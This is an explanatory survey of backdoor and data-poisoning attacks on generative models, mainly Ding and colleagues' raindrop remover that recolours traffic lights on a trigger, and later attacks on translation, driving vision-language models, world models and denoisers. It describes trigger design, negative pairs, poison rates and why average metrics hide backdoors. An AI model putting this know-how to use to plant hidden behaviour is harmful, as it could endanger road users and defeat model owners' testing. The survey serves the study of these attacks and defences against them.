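# Trojan Triggers in Deep Generative Models: How Poisoned Training Data Hides a Second Task

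## Generative models, poisoned training data and triggers

A generative model is a machine-learning model that produces data such as images, text or speech. A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden task that an attacker has trained the model to perform only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be a small picture, a word or a particular pattern of noise. Without it, the model does only its main task, the one its owner wants, and routine testing does not reveal the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Ding, Tian and colleagues trained a network that removes raindrops from camera images and also turns red traffic lights green when a cartoon pattern is in view.

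Attackers usually get the hidden task into the model through its training examples. Researchers developed this method on classifiers, which only choose a label from a fixed list, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. The method is more complicated for generative models, partly because they come in two kinds with different training data.

### Conditional and unconditional models

An unconditional model turns random noise into a sample, such as an image of a face. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, write the model as a function $G$ of a vector of random numbers $z$. Training adjusts $G$ until its outputs follow the same distribution as the training data. The user cannot ask for a particular face; each new draw of $z$ yields another one.

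A conditional model generates an output constrained by an input. For example, it might remove the rain from a photograph or make a picture from a written prompt. It needs training data made up of inputs paired with their matching outputs, whereas an unconditional model can train on photographs alone.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images during training. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, with or without a prompt to guide it. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it, and generates text by repeating this prediction. A model's family does not determine whether it is conditional. For example,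 the raindrop remover trains against a discriminator, as a GAN does, but maps one image to another.

### BadNets: a stamp and a false label

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by adding or altering training examples. Some poisoning severely reduces a model's accuracy. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the owner can usually see this damage in the standard performance figures. A backdoor leaves those figures largely unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor attack by poisoning to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*.

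Gu and colleagues began with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copy a false label, such as labeling a 1 as a 5. They then retrained the network on the enlarged set, repeating the experiment for all 90 combinations of true and false digit. The retrained network's error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean images, and it gave altered images the false label at least 99.91% of the time.

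The next experiment used American traffic signs and a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs, and their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three percentage points of the baseline. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

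The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues replaced the network's last layers and trained the new ones on Swedish signs, as someone adapting a downloaded model would. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that had never been poisoned.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has added or altered. In the digit experiment, raising the rate made the attack fail less often on stamped images but caused more errors on clean ones. The attack already worked at a rate of 10%.

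To explain how one network can hold both behaviours, Gu and colleagues suggest imagining two networks, one that classifies the digit and one that detects the stamp, with a final layer that changes the first network's answer when the second finds the stamp. The user fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network, but training on the poisoned set finds weights that imitate this arrangement inside a single network. The team found filters in the first layer of the poisoned digit classifier that seemed dedicated to the stamp.

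### Pairs of data instead of labels

A backdoored digit classifier can at worst output the wrong digit. A conditional generative model outputs a whole image or sentence instead of a label, so the attacker plants a data-to-data pair in the training data rather than the data-to-label pair used in BadNets. Ding and colleagues edit both images in the pair, adding one object to the input and a different object to the same place in the output. The network learns this edit as a second mapping.

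They call the hidden task a "by-product" and stress that it need not be related to the main one, just as removing rain is unrelated to the colour of traffic lights. The target output is whatever the attacker wants to see when the trigger is present. It could equally be an altered road sign, a mistranslated number or one fixed picture, as long as the network can learn to produce it.

An unconditional model does not fit this scheme, because its training set contains no inputs. The training code generates fresh noise, so an attacker who can only add pictures has nowhere to put a trigger. Rawat and colleagues still tried plain poisoning on GANs. In theory, if a tenth of the training pictures are the attacker's, a tenth of the generator's outputs will be too, for every user and without a trigger. In their experiments, the generator reproduced the target reasonably well only when the target made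 up at least 10% of the training set, and by then the attack was no longer stealthy and training had become unstable. To tie the target to a particular $z$, they used methods that change the training objective.

### One objective with two terms

Training minimises an average loss, where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's output lies from the output given in the example. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, treat a poisoned dataset as a mixture: an example comes from the attacker's distribution with probability $p$, the poison rate, and from the clean distribution otherwise. The average loss then splits in the same proportion:

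$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\big] + p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),\,y')\big]$$

$f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples. The pair $(x, y)$ is a clean input and its correct output, and $(x', y')$ is an input containing the trigger and the attacker's target. The attacker adds the second term by poisoning the data, so the victim's training code minimises this sum without being modified.

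Both terms can be small together if the trigger keeps their inputs apart. With squared error as the loss, the best output for a given input is the average of the outputs paired with it in the training data, weighted by how often each occurs. That average is the proper output for an input that occurs only in clean examples, and the attacker's target for one that occurs only in the attacker's examples. In either case, it doesn't depend on $p$. The model has to compromise only when the same input appears in both groups, and a compromise between a red light and a green one would be a muddy blend. A trigger that never occurs naturally prevents this overlap. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner is always dark in clean digit images.

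Wang and colleagues prove similar results for triggers that shift every input by a fixed amount. For a trigger of a given size, the best direction is the one in which clean data become sparse fastest. If clean data do not vary in some direction, as when a pixel is always dark, the trigger can in theory be arbitrarily faint.

The model also needs spare capacity to learn the second task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) defines memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a family of classifiers can memorise in addition to the correct answers. A data-poisoning backdoor exists whenever this capacity is above zero, and a capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at once. If the capacity is zero, no such backdoor can succeed under the paper's conditions. Large image generators plausibly have similar spare capacity, but these theorems concern classifiers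 and do not prove it.

Because losses of this sort are never negative, the average loss on clean examples can be at most $L/(1-p)$, while the average loss on poisoned ones can be as high as $L/p$. At a poison rate of 1%, these limits are about 1.01 times $L$ and 100 times $L$. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a bound of the first type on clean-data risk, with $k/n$ in place of $p$ for $k$ poisoned samples among $n$. If the overall loss is low after training on a lightly poisoned set, the model therefore almost certainly does well on the main task. There is no comparable guarantee for the hidden task, so an experiment is needed to show whether the model learned it.

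An attacker who writes the training code can correct the imbalance. Rawat and colleagues train on a stealth loss for normal outputs plus $\lambda$ times a fidelity loss for the target, where $\lambda$ can be any positive number. In *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) write classifier attacks in much the same form. They recover BadNets by setting the weight to the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the poison rate. At a 1% poison rate that weight is about 0.01. Rawat and colleagues use a weight of 1 in most of their experiments, which by the same ratio would require poisoning half the training set. The comparison is rough because their two losses measure different things, but it gives an idea of how much an attacker gains by controlling the training.

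### What the attacker can touch

Wang and colleagues list three routes to a backdoor, which differ in the access they require.

A data-only attacker can change training examples but not the training code, the loss function or the weights. Such an attacker might offer a dataset for download or get material into a web-scale collection. Vassilev and colleagues note that some datasets are published as lists of web links, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the linked domains and replace their content.

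An attacker who controls the training process trains or fine-tunes the model and then hands it to the victim. Li and colleagues give the examples of an untrusted cloud platform and a finished model offered for download. Finished models are in demand because training one can take a lot of computation. Rawat and colleagues report that StyleGAN, a well-known face generator, takes up to 40 GPU days to train.

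The remaining route is to edit the weights directly. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes EvilEdit, an attack on text-to-image models that changes a small number of parameters in the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to the picture. The attack uses no data or training.

Only the data-only attacker carries out data poisoning in the strict sense. Vassilev and colleagues call it model poisoning when the adversary controls the model and its parameters. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) uses "poisoning" more loosely, for tampering with the data, the learning process or the weights. Sources even disagree about individual attacks. *Backdoor Sentinel* presents BadDiffusion, an early attack on unconditional diffusion models, as data poisoning. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), however, traces the first diffusion backdoors to a modified forward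 process, with a citation from the same year as BadDiffusion. A data-only attacker cannot modify this process, which is the step in training that adds the noise.

BadNets plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Li and colleagues hold that it works in every scenario, including when the attacker offers a dataset for download. But in the BadNets paper, Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious trainer, and in some of the digit runs they had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge. Those runs are weak evidence about an attacker who can only supply data, since that attacker can't change these settings.

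A defender's options also depend on access. A victim who acquired a poisoned dataset can inspect the data and control the training, but one who downloaded a finished model can examine only the model.

### Measuring the two requirements

For a backdoor to work, the model must perform like an honestly trained one on inputs without the trigger. It must also reliably produce the target output when the trigger is present, and not otherwise. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful when the model's error on clean inputs and its error on triggered inputs are both of the same order as an honestly trained model's error on clean inputs. Someone also has to get the trigger into the input once the model is in use, so Vassilev and colleagues class backdoors as attacks that need control of test data as well as training data.

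Li and colleagues add another quantity, the chance that a person or program will notice the poisoned examples. This chance matters most for a data-only attacker, because the victim can open the dataset that contains the examples.

| Score | What it measures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Average squared pixel error between an output and a reference image, on a logarithmic scale in decibels | Higher is closer |
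| SSIM (structural similarity) | Agreement in brightness, contrast and structure between small regions of the two images | 1 means identical |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between the statistics of generated and real images, computed on features from an image-recognition network | Lower is better |
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs that yield the target output | Higher means a more reliable backdoor |

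PSNR and SSIM need a reference image, so they suit conditional models, where the rainy photograph has a dry counterpart. FID compares whole collections, so it also works where no single correct output exists. All three are mostly used to check the main task, and they can miss a hidden one. For example, if a restored image has a PSNR of 30 decibels and a traffic light covering a thousandth of its pixels is then badly altered, with a squared error of 0.25 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the PSNR of the whole image falls only to about 29. FID can also miss a backdoor. In Rawat and colleagues' digit experiments, a clean GAN scored 7.68 and one of the backdoored versions scored 6.98, which is slightly better because lower scores are better.

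Attack success rate comes from work on classifiers, where a prediction either matches the target label or does not. A generated picture almost never matches its target pixel for pixel, so researchers have to decide how close it must be to count as a success, and two success rates are comparable only if they use the same rule. Rawat and colleagues instead report the squared difference between the target and the generator's output.

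## A raindrop-removal network that changes traffic lights

The network that recolours traffic lights was one of three that Ding and colleagues attacked. The others enlarge images and translate text. As far as the team knew, nobody had studied the security risks of training deep generative models. They presented the work at the SecureComm conference in October 2019. Its title in the proceedings is *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (2019), but the team's own copy has "Poisoning Attack" in place of "Trojan Attack".

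### Why a car might clean its camera images

A self-driving car uses neural networks to detect traffic lights, signs and other vehicles in its camera images. Raindrops on the lens blur or hide parts of the scene, which causes these networks to make mistakes. One remedy is to put a restoration network between the camera and the detection networks, which then receive only the cleaned image. If the restoration network changes the colour of a traffic light, every later stage uses the wrong colour.

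*I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) gave good evidence for this arrangement. It reports that raindrops on the lens severely disrupted a network that detects road markings. A de-raining network that cleaned the images first restored its performance and ran in real time. Ding and colleagues describe such preprocessing as the widely adopted solution to bad weather.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), detectors did worse on de-rained images than on the original rainy ones, apparently because de-raining smoothed away edges that detectors rely on. *MWFormer* (2024) tested restoration on photographs with raindrops, the defect that Ding and colleagues' network removes. Its model helped a standard detector slightly, while competing models had little effect or made detection worse. However, *Leveraging Scene Geometry and Depth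 Information for Robust Image Deraining* (2024) reports that de-raining raised the share of vehicles a detector found from 54% to 90% on one set of rainy driving images.

The main alternative to cleaning images first is to train the detector directly on bad-weather images. Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, produce such images with a diffusion model that follows editing instructions. According to *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025), restoring images before detection generally performs worse than this direct training. *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026) still lists restoration among current approaches, but cites a comparison in which restored images did not necessarily give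 the best detection. *Global Modeling Matters* (2025) nevertheless calls preprocessing for other vision tasks a core function of restoration, and tests its model on 2,496 real rainy driving scenes.

None of these studies documents a restoration network in a production car. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical pipeline in which raw sensor data go straight to the models for localisation, detection and segmentation. "Widely adopted" is therefore probably too strong, and the raindrop attack is best read as a demonstration on a component that a car might have.

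### Three routes to the training data

Ding and colleagues describe three ways an attacker could get a Trojan into a company's model. A malicious insider, or a spy from a competing company, can add or replace training images, especially where the company keeps collecting data from outside. An external attacker can break into the company's training system, or the cloud service it rents, and alter the data there. An attacker can also train and publish a poisoned model, then wait for a startup short of money or engineers to download and fine-tune it.

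The insider and the intruder can both carry out the attack by changing only the training data. Someone who publishes a model also controls how it is trained, but in these experiments the poisoned data alone create the hidden task, without a change to the loss function. The published model's hidden task also has to survive the startup's fine-tuning. As evidence that it can, Ding and colleagues cite their fine-pruning test, after which the repaired network turned red lights black instead of green.

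The attacker also has to work out how much data to poison. Ding and colleagues poison some of the pairs, train the target network, measure its performance on the hidden task, and raise or lower the amount until they have narrowed down the smallest one that works. An insider could plausibly do the same. Someone who only contributes photographs would have to experiment on a copy of the network with similar data, and Ding and colleagues did not test whether an amount found that way also works in the victim's training run.

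### Poisoned pairs, with and without a trigger

In a share of the raindrop remover's training pairs, the attacker pastes a red traffic light at a random position in the rainy photograph and a green light at the same position in the clean one. The rest of each pair is unchanged, so it still teaches the network to remove raindrops. Training rewards the network for reproducing the clean photograph, so on these pairs it also rewards turning the red light green.

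Ding and colleagues call this the ordinary poisoning attack. It has no trigger, so the network changes every red light it can recognise, and anyone who tests it on a street scene with a red light has a good chance of seeing the problem.

In their Trojan attack, the network changes the light's colour only when the cartoon pattern is present. They use two kinds of poisoned pair in equal numbers. In a positive pair, both photographs contain the pattern, and the light is red in the rainy photograph and green in the clean one. In a negative pair, neither photograph contains the pattern, and the light is red in both.

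The trigger would probably not work without the negative pairs, even though they look harmless and teach only that a red light should stay red. Suppose the attacker supplies only positive pairs and the original photographs contain few traffic lights. Nearly every red light in the training set then turns green. The network can fit those examples by recolouring only red lights near the pattern or by recolouring all red lights. Both rules give the same loss, so nothing in the data favours the one the attacker wants, and the result could easily be the ordinary attack again.

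Negative pairs cause the simpler rule to produce large errors. Suppose a red light has brightness 200 in the red channel and 0 in the green channel, and a green light has the reverse. If positive and negative pairs are equally common and the loss is squared error, a network that ignores the pattern minimizes its loss by outputting the average, 100 in each channel, which is always wrong by 100 levels in both. A network that detects the pattern can output the correct colour for both kinds of pair, so training pushes the network towards using the trigger.

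Ding and colleagues do not report a run without negative pairs. The nearest test is in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which attacks vision-language models, which take in images and a written question and answer in text. For each triggered image, the training data also includes the same image without the trigger object, paired with the model's normal answer. The models gave the dangerous answer on 0.3% to 1.1% of ordinary images when trained with these counterparts, and on 96% to 100% when trained without them. This test is harsher than leaving out Ding and colleagues' negative pairs would be, because it removed every normal example, whereas the raindrop remover would still train on more than 90% clean pairs. In both cases, though, the failure is of the same kind, with the model producing the attacker's output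 when the trigger is absent. Attackers still use negative examples. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) adds examples with only half of a two-part trigger, so that a robot-control model learns to act normally on either half alone.

The network can learn to connect the pattern with the light only if both appear in the same training sample. For the triggered attack on the raindrop remover, Ding and colleagues used a training set of smaller images to make this more likely. An attacker who can only poison the data might not control the image size, and the paper does not report how the triggered attack performs on the larger images. Because the attack depends on the pattern and the light appearing together, the team proposes training on random crops as a defence.

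Ding and colleagues also show that careful placement of the pasted objects can make them harder for a human inspector to spot.

### Results on three networks

DeRaindrop Net, the raindrop remover, finds the pixels affected by drops and then fills them in. RCAN, the image enlarger, turns a small picture into a large, sharp one. Unlike DeRaindrop Net, it trains without a discriminator. OpenNMT translates text with a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. Ding and colleagues trained all three on the datasets from the systems' original papers. To test the image attacks, they used separate collections of traffic lights and signs photographed from vehicles.

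The damage to the main task is the percentage by which a poisoned network's score falls below that of a cleanly trained one. The hidden task is scored by comparing the network's input and output with the target object, such as the green light. The gain is the output's similarity score minus the input's, as a percentage of the output's score. For the triggered traffic light, the gain in SSIM was 61.46%, so the output's score was about 2.6 times the input's.

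| Network and hidden task | Pairs altered | Pixels altered | Gain in similarity to the target (SSIM, PSNR) | Loss on the main task (SSIM, PSNR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRaindrop, speed-limit sign | 6.25% | 0.173% | 9.47%, 27.92% | 0.01%, 0.73% |
| DeRaindrop, traffic light | 6.25% | 0.103% | 65.60%, 53.05% | 0.13%, 0.66% |
| DeRaindrop, traffic light with trigger | 6.25% | 0.441% | 61.46%, 44.16% | 0.35%, 1.56% |
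| RCAN, traffic light | 20% | 0.008% | 63.82%, 44.07% | 0.02%, 0.13% |
| RCAN, traffic sign | 20% | 0.023% | 7.41%, 17.64% | 0.00%, 0.08% |
| RCAN, traffic sign with trigger | 20% | 0.046% | 5.38%, 17.23% | 0.06%, 0.18% |

The triggered traffic light did the most damage to the main task, but it lowered PSNR by only 1.56% and SSIM by 0.35%. PSNR is logarithmic, so the percentage somewhat understates the change. For a network that scores 30 decibels, a 1.56% fall is about 0.47 decibels, or 11% more squared error, which is still hard to see in a photograph. A developer would also have trouble noticing it in the scores, with only the poisoned network and no clean one for comparison.

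Adding the trigger reduced the SSIM gain for the traffic light only slightly, from 65.60% to 61.46%. The lights took up a larger share of the pixels, 0.441% against 0.103%, even though each poisoned image contained two lights instead of five. This is probably because the images were smaller, so a light of the same size filled more of each one.

The gains for signs are smaller than those for lights, but this may have more to do with the similarity measure than with the attack. On the raindrop remover, the hidden task changes a 30 km/h limit to 80 km/h. The two signs differ in only one digit, so the input already closely resembles the target and the similarity score cannot rise much. For the same reason, a gain of 9.47% does not establish that the new digit was legible, and the paper's only evidence of legibility is example pictures.

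For RCAN's triggered sign, the paper's text reports one sign per poisoned image, but its table lists two. The share of altered pixels is exactly double that of the untriggered sign, which fits the table.

Translation needed far fewer poisoned examples than the image tasks. In the attack without a separate trigger, Ding and colleagues altered 0.0309% of the sentence pairs, and OpenNMT then translated "Falling rock." as the German for "speed limit 100 km/h". The source sentence is so specific that it almost serves as a trigger. BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, fell by 0.86%.

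When the number in front of "trillion" is 2, the backdoored network translates the word into German as "Millionen" (millions) instead of "Billionen", which makes the amount a million times too small. BLEU fell by just 0.03%. Unlike a cartoon pattern, "2 trillion" appears in ordinary text, so the backdoor could fire without an attacker. Correctly translated sentence pairs containing the phrase would also work against the poisoned ones during training.

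Ding and colleagues give the poison rate for this attack as 0.82% in the text and 0.0820% in the table. The smaller figure is more plausible, because they also report altering 0.0014% of the words in the whole dataset. If half the poisoned pairs are positive and each of these has one altered word, sentences would be about 29 words long at the lower rate and about 290 words long at the higher rate, which is far longer than people usually write.

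### How an average score hides a changed light

PSNR depends on the average error over the whole picture, so changing a traffic light barely lowers it. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a score of 30 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error of about 65. A traffic light that covers 0.1% of the picture and is wrong by 100 grey levels adds 10 to that error (0.1% of 100 squared), which lowers the score to about 29.4 decibels.

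That is a loss of 2%, close to the 1.56% that the raindrop remover lost on its main task under the triggered attack. A uniform extra error of about three grey levels across the whole picture would lower the PSNR by the same amount, and nobody would notice it. PSNR therefore can't be used to tell this faint haze from a red light that has turned green.

Averaging over a test set dilutes the error further. If one test picture in a hundred contains the altered light, the average score falls by only 0.006 decibels. An ordinary test set doesn't contain the cartoon pattern that triggers the hidden task, so the task never runs and the test shows no loss from it. Running a traffic-light detector on the pictures before and after restoration would be a better check than PSNR and could expose the untriggered attack, but it would not expose the triggered one unless the tester happened to include the pattern.

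Researchers still judge restoration networks largely by these averages. For example, *Uncertainty-Guided Adverse Weather Restoration via Gated Transformer Network* (2026) uses PSNR and SSIM scores on several bad-weather test sets to support its claim of the best performance.

### From edited photographs to the road

Ding and colleagues also report average gains in similarity but no success rate, so a gain of 61% could mean that the network recoloured most lights completely and missed a few, or that it left many of them halfway between red and green. They do not define when a light counts as green or report whether the output would have fooled a traffic-light detector. The table gives a single figure for each attack, with no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences between rows may be noise.

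The lights, signs and patterns in the poisoned pairs were pasted in digitally. On a real street, someone would have to put the cartoon pattern where the camera sees it together with the light, and the network would have to recognise it from changing distances and angles, possibly through a raindrop. The paper includes no test with a vehicle and leaves the effects of sensors and other practical conditions to future work. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* dismisses pixel-level triggers as impractical in the real world and uses the movements of other vehicles as its trigger.

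Ni and colleagues offer better evidence that a physical object can serve as a trigger. They trained a vision-language model to recommend sudden acceleration when an image contains a red balloon, using training images with the balloon added by an editing program. When they tested the model on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, it recommended acceleration in 92% of them. The trigger tended to fail in cluttered scenes. A backdoor learned from edited images can therefore respond to the real object, at least if the object is large and brightly coloured. In this attack, the attacker trains the model with a loss that sets the balance between triggered and normal examples, then supplies it to the carmaker, so the result does not carry over directly to an attacker who can only add data.

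### Backdoors in newer driving models

Much of the later work on driving backdoors studies vision-language models, because researchers want to use them to explain a scene or choose a manoeuvre. These models also train on pairs, each matching images and a question with a written answer. An attacker can plant a sentence in the answer, much as Ding and colleagues planted a green light in the target image.

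In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned training data so that a reflection in an image would delay the model's answer. They added faint reflections of objects such as cars or birds to 10% of the training images and put a long, irrelevant opening before the correct answers for those images. The fine-tuning used the standard loss, so an attacker who controlled only the data could do the same. The attack succeeded in producing the long opening on 0% to 46% of triggered images, depending on the model, the reflected object and the opening. In one case the average answer grew from 177 words to 229. The correct answer typically still followed, but the wait would have delayed a car that depended on it.

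Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, which combines two triggers. An image generator added graffiti to walls in the street scenes, and the question was written in another language, such as Chinese, while the normal training questions were in English. The victim model was a small system that answers questions about driving scenes, tested in versions with 235 million and 769 million parameters. They call it DriveVLM, but it is not the driving planner of the same name. At poison rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the success rates were 75%, 85% and 100% on the smaller version and 75%, 95% and 100% on the larger.

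Most of this success comes from the change of language. When the team trained the attack with graffiti alone, the success rate averaged 30% on the smaller model and 11.67% on the larger. With the language change alone, it averaged 85% and 95%. On the larger model, that was better than using both triggers together, which averaged 90%. The attack is therefore less threatening on the road than the graffiti suggests, because a stranger who can paint a wall usually can't choose what language the car's software uses for its questions.

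Wang, Liang and colleagues say that the backdoor responds only to both triggers together. But they report a false-positive rate only for clean samples, averaging 0.19% on the smaller model and zero on the larger. That rate doesn't show how the models respond to a Chinese question without graffiti, which is the case that negative examples are meant to cover. All their success rates at individual poison rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests that they may have used as few as 20 triggered test cases. If so, the difference between 90% and 95% is one test case, which is very little evidence.

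The paper also claims that the backdoor improves normal performance. One measure of word overlap with the reference answers rose on the smaller model, from 62.03 to between 63.50 and 65.48. But two other measures of answer quality fell, one from 71.98 to about 70 and the other from 3.20 to about 3.07. These mixed results support the weaker claim that ordinary scores would not reveal the backdoor. It is also unclear how much of the attack can be done by poisoning data alone. The paper presents it as data poisoning, but the method also involves weighting the attack's share of the loss and choosing which parameters to train, and an attacker who can only alter the training data controls neither.

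The modern attack most similar to the traffic-light attack is *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026), which targets a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video from the previous ones. A separate module uses the world model's internal representation to plan the car's path. Each training example has four observed frames and four future frames. In the poisoned examples, the attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the observed frames and leaves the future frames untouched. Since the rider was never in the original video, the future frames show an empty road, and the model learns to predict that such riders will vanish.

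This is a data-to-data pair in which only the input needs editing. The rider is both the trigger and the object that disappears, so the attacker does not have to teach the model to connect two objects, which Ding and colleagues did with their negative pairs. The threat model is also data-only, since the attacker just adds clips to the fine-tuning set. The victim trains with the standard objective and never sees a false path label.

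Shuai and colleagues poisoned 5% of 28,130 clips, or about 1,400. They counted an attack as successful only if the rider was absent from all four predicted frames, which happened in 92.5% of the triggered tests. The planning module selected continuing or accelerating in 90.3% of tests where it should have slowed or stopped. Both failures occurred together in 86.2%, so when the rider was missing from the prediction, the plan was also unsafe about 93% of the time. Ding and colleagues did not comparably measure how their altered images would affect the rest of the car.

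Shuai and colleagues tested only one world model with one planning module, on recorded clips with the rider edited in. No real or simulated vehicle acted on the plans, so the experiment could not show whether the system would have corrected the mistake using later frames before the car reached the rider.

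## Denoising and super-resolution networks that return the attacker's picture

Ding and colleagues' raindrop remover changed one object and left the rest of the photograph alone, but later attacks on image-restoration networks replace the whole picture. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked denoisers, which remove grain from a photograph, and super-resolution networks, which enlarge one. Their backdoored networks return a fixed picture of a bug whenever the input contains a faint pattern. The attacker controls the whole training process and offers the trained network for download.

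Jiang and colleagues call their attack the first backdoor attack on image-to-image networks. Ding and colleagues had attacked RCAN, a super-resolution network, five years earlier, but the later paper does not cite them. The later attack is new in how much it changes the output. On triggered images, the network returns the attacker's picture, which is unrelated to the input, instead of a restored image.

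### A faint pattern as the trigger

An adversarial perturbation is a small, carefully computed change to an image that can cause a neural network to make large errors. It is universal if the same pattern works on many different images. To compute a universal perturbation for the network they want to attack, Jiang and colleagues add a pattern to a few ordinary images, measure how far the network's outputs are from the bug, and adjust the pattern to reduce that distance. No pixel may change by more than 15 of the 255 brightness levels.

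The pattern only has to push the output towards the bug, which leaves less for the backdoor training to do. The idea comes from attacks on classifiers, where a similar pattern pushes images towards the attacker's label.

Training then combines the usual restoration loss on ordinary images with a backdoor loss, which measures how far the output for a triggered image is from the attacker's picture. If the attacker simply adds the two losses, the larger can dominate training.

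### Gradient conflict

Training changes the weights in small steps, each taken opposite to the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The main task's loss has gradient $g_m$ and the hidden task's loss has gradient $g_b$. The two gradients conflict when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative. A step that helps the hidden task then harms the main task.

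PCGrad, a method from research on training one network for several tasks, removes the conflicting part. Whenever the two gradients conflict, Jiang and colleagues replace the hidden task's gradient with

$$g_b' = g_b - \frac{g_b \cdot g_m}{\|g_m\|^2}\, g_m$$

The new gradient is at right angles to $g_m$, so to a first approximation it doesn't affect the main task. For example, a network with only two weights might have $g_m = (1, 0)$ and $g_b = (-2, 3)$. Their sum is $(-1, 3)$, and a small step against it raises the main loss. The projection changes $g_b$ to $(0, 3)$, so the sum becomes $(1, 3)$, and a small step against it lowers both losses.

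PCGrad and two other methods that adjust the balance during training made the loss fall faster than fixed weights of 0.9 for the main task and 0.1 for the hidden one. The final networks were not much better, though. With the faint perturbation as the trigger, PCGrad reproduced the bug slightly more closely on all five denoisers, but the fixed weights restored ordinary images better on four of them. The choice of trigger had a much larger effect than the choice of balancing method.

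### Triggers that damage the main task

Jiang and colleagues compared their perturbation with six triggers from attacks on classifiers. These are the results for MPRNet, one of the denoisers, trained with PCGrad:

| Trigger | Ordinary images: SSIM with the correct image | Triggered images: SSIM with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 0.9081 | – |
| Faint perturbation | 0.9151 | 0.9995 |
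| Bug picture blended in faintly | 0.8853 | 0.9944 |
| Bug picture as a reflection | 0.8831 | 0.9957 |
| Visible patch in a corner | 0.7452 | 0.9884 |
| Colour shift | 0.7430 | 0.8587 |
| Photo filter | 0.7390 | 0.9305 |
| Fixed noise pattern | 0.7240 | 0.9963 |

Most of the triggers reliably produce the bug, but four seriously damage the denoising. A user who never saw the trigger would probably still notice a fall in SSIM from 0.908 to 0.745. The perturbation scores slightly higher than the clean network, probably by chance.

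The damage from the patch is surprising, because a visible patch clearly separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, so the network can in principle learn both tasks. The difficulty is probably in finding such a solution by ordinary training. The damage also varies between networks. With the patch and PCGrad, the SSIM on ordinary images was 0.858 for the denoiser MIRNet but only 0.499 for the denoiser ESRGAN. With the perturbation, all five denoisers stayed within 0.012 of their clean versions.

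On super-resolution, the patch could fail in the opposite way. With the patch backdoor, ESRGAN still enlarged images almost normally, with an SSIM of 0.855 against 0.865 for the clean network, but its triggered outputs hardly resembled the bug, with an SSIM of 0.269. The corresponding scores for the perturbation were 0.873 and 0.997. Jiang and colleagues report that the perturbation was the only trigger that worked well on all the super-resolution networks.

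They also measured how noticeable each trigger was using LPIPS, a distance between images computed from the features of an image-recognition network. By this measure, the corner patch was the least noticeable trigger, at 0.007 on the denoising test images compared with 0.032 for the perturbation. They suggest that LPIPS is less sensitive to small local changes, so it may not reliably reflect what a person would see.

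### Super-resolution with a poisoned reference image

Some super-resolution networks enlarge a small image by borrowing texture from a sharp reference image of similar content. In *BadRefSR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the trigger in the reference image. In the poisoned examples, they leave the small image unchanged and replace the correct enlargement with one fixed photograph. They argue that users pay little attention to the reference because it does not appear in the result.

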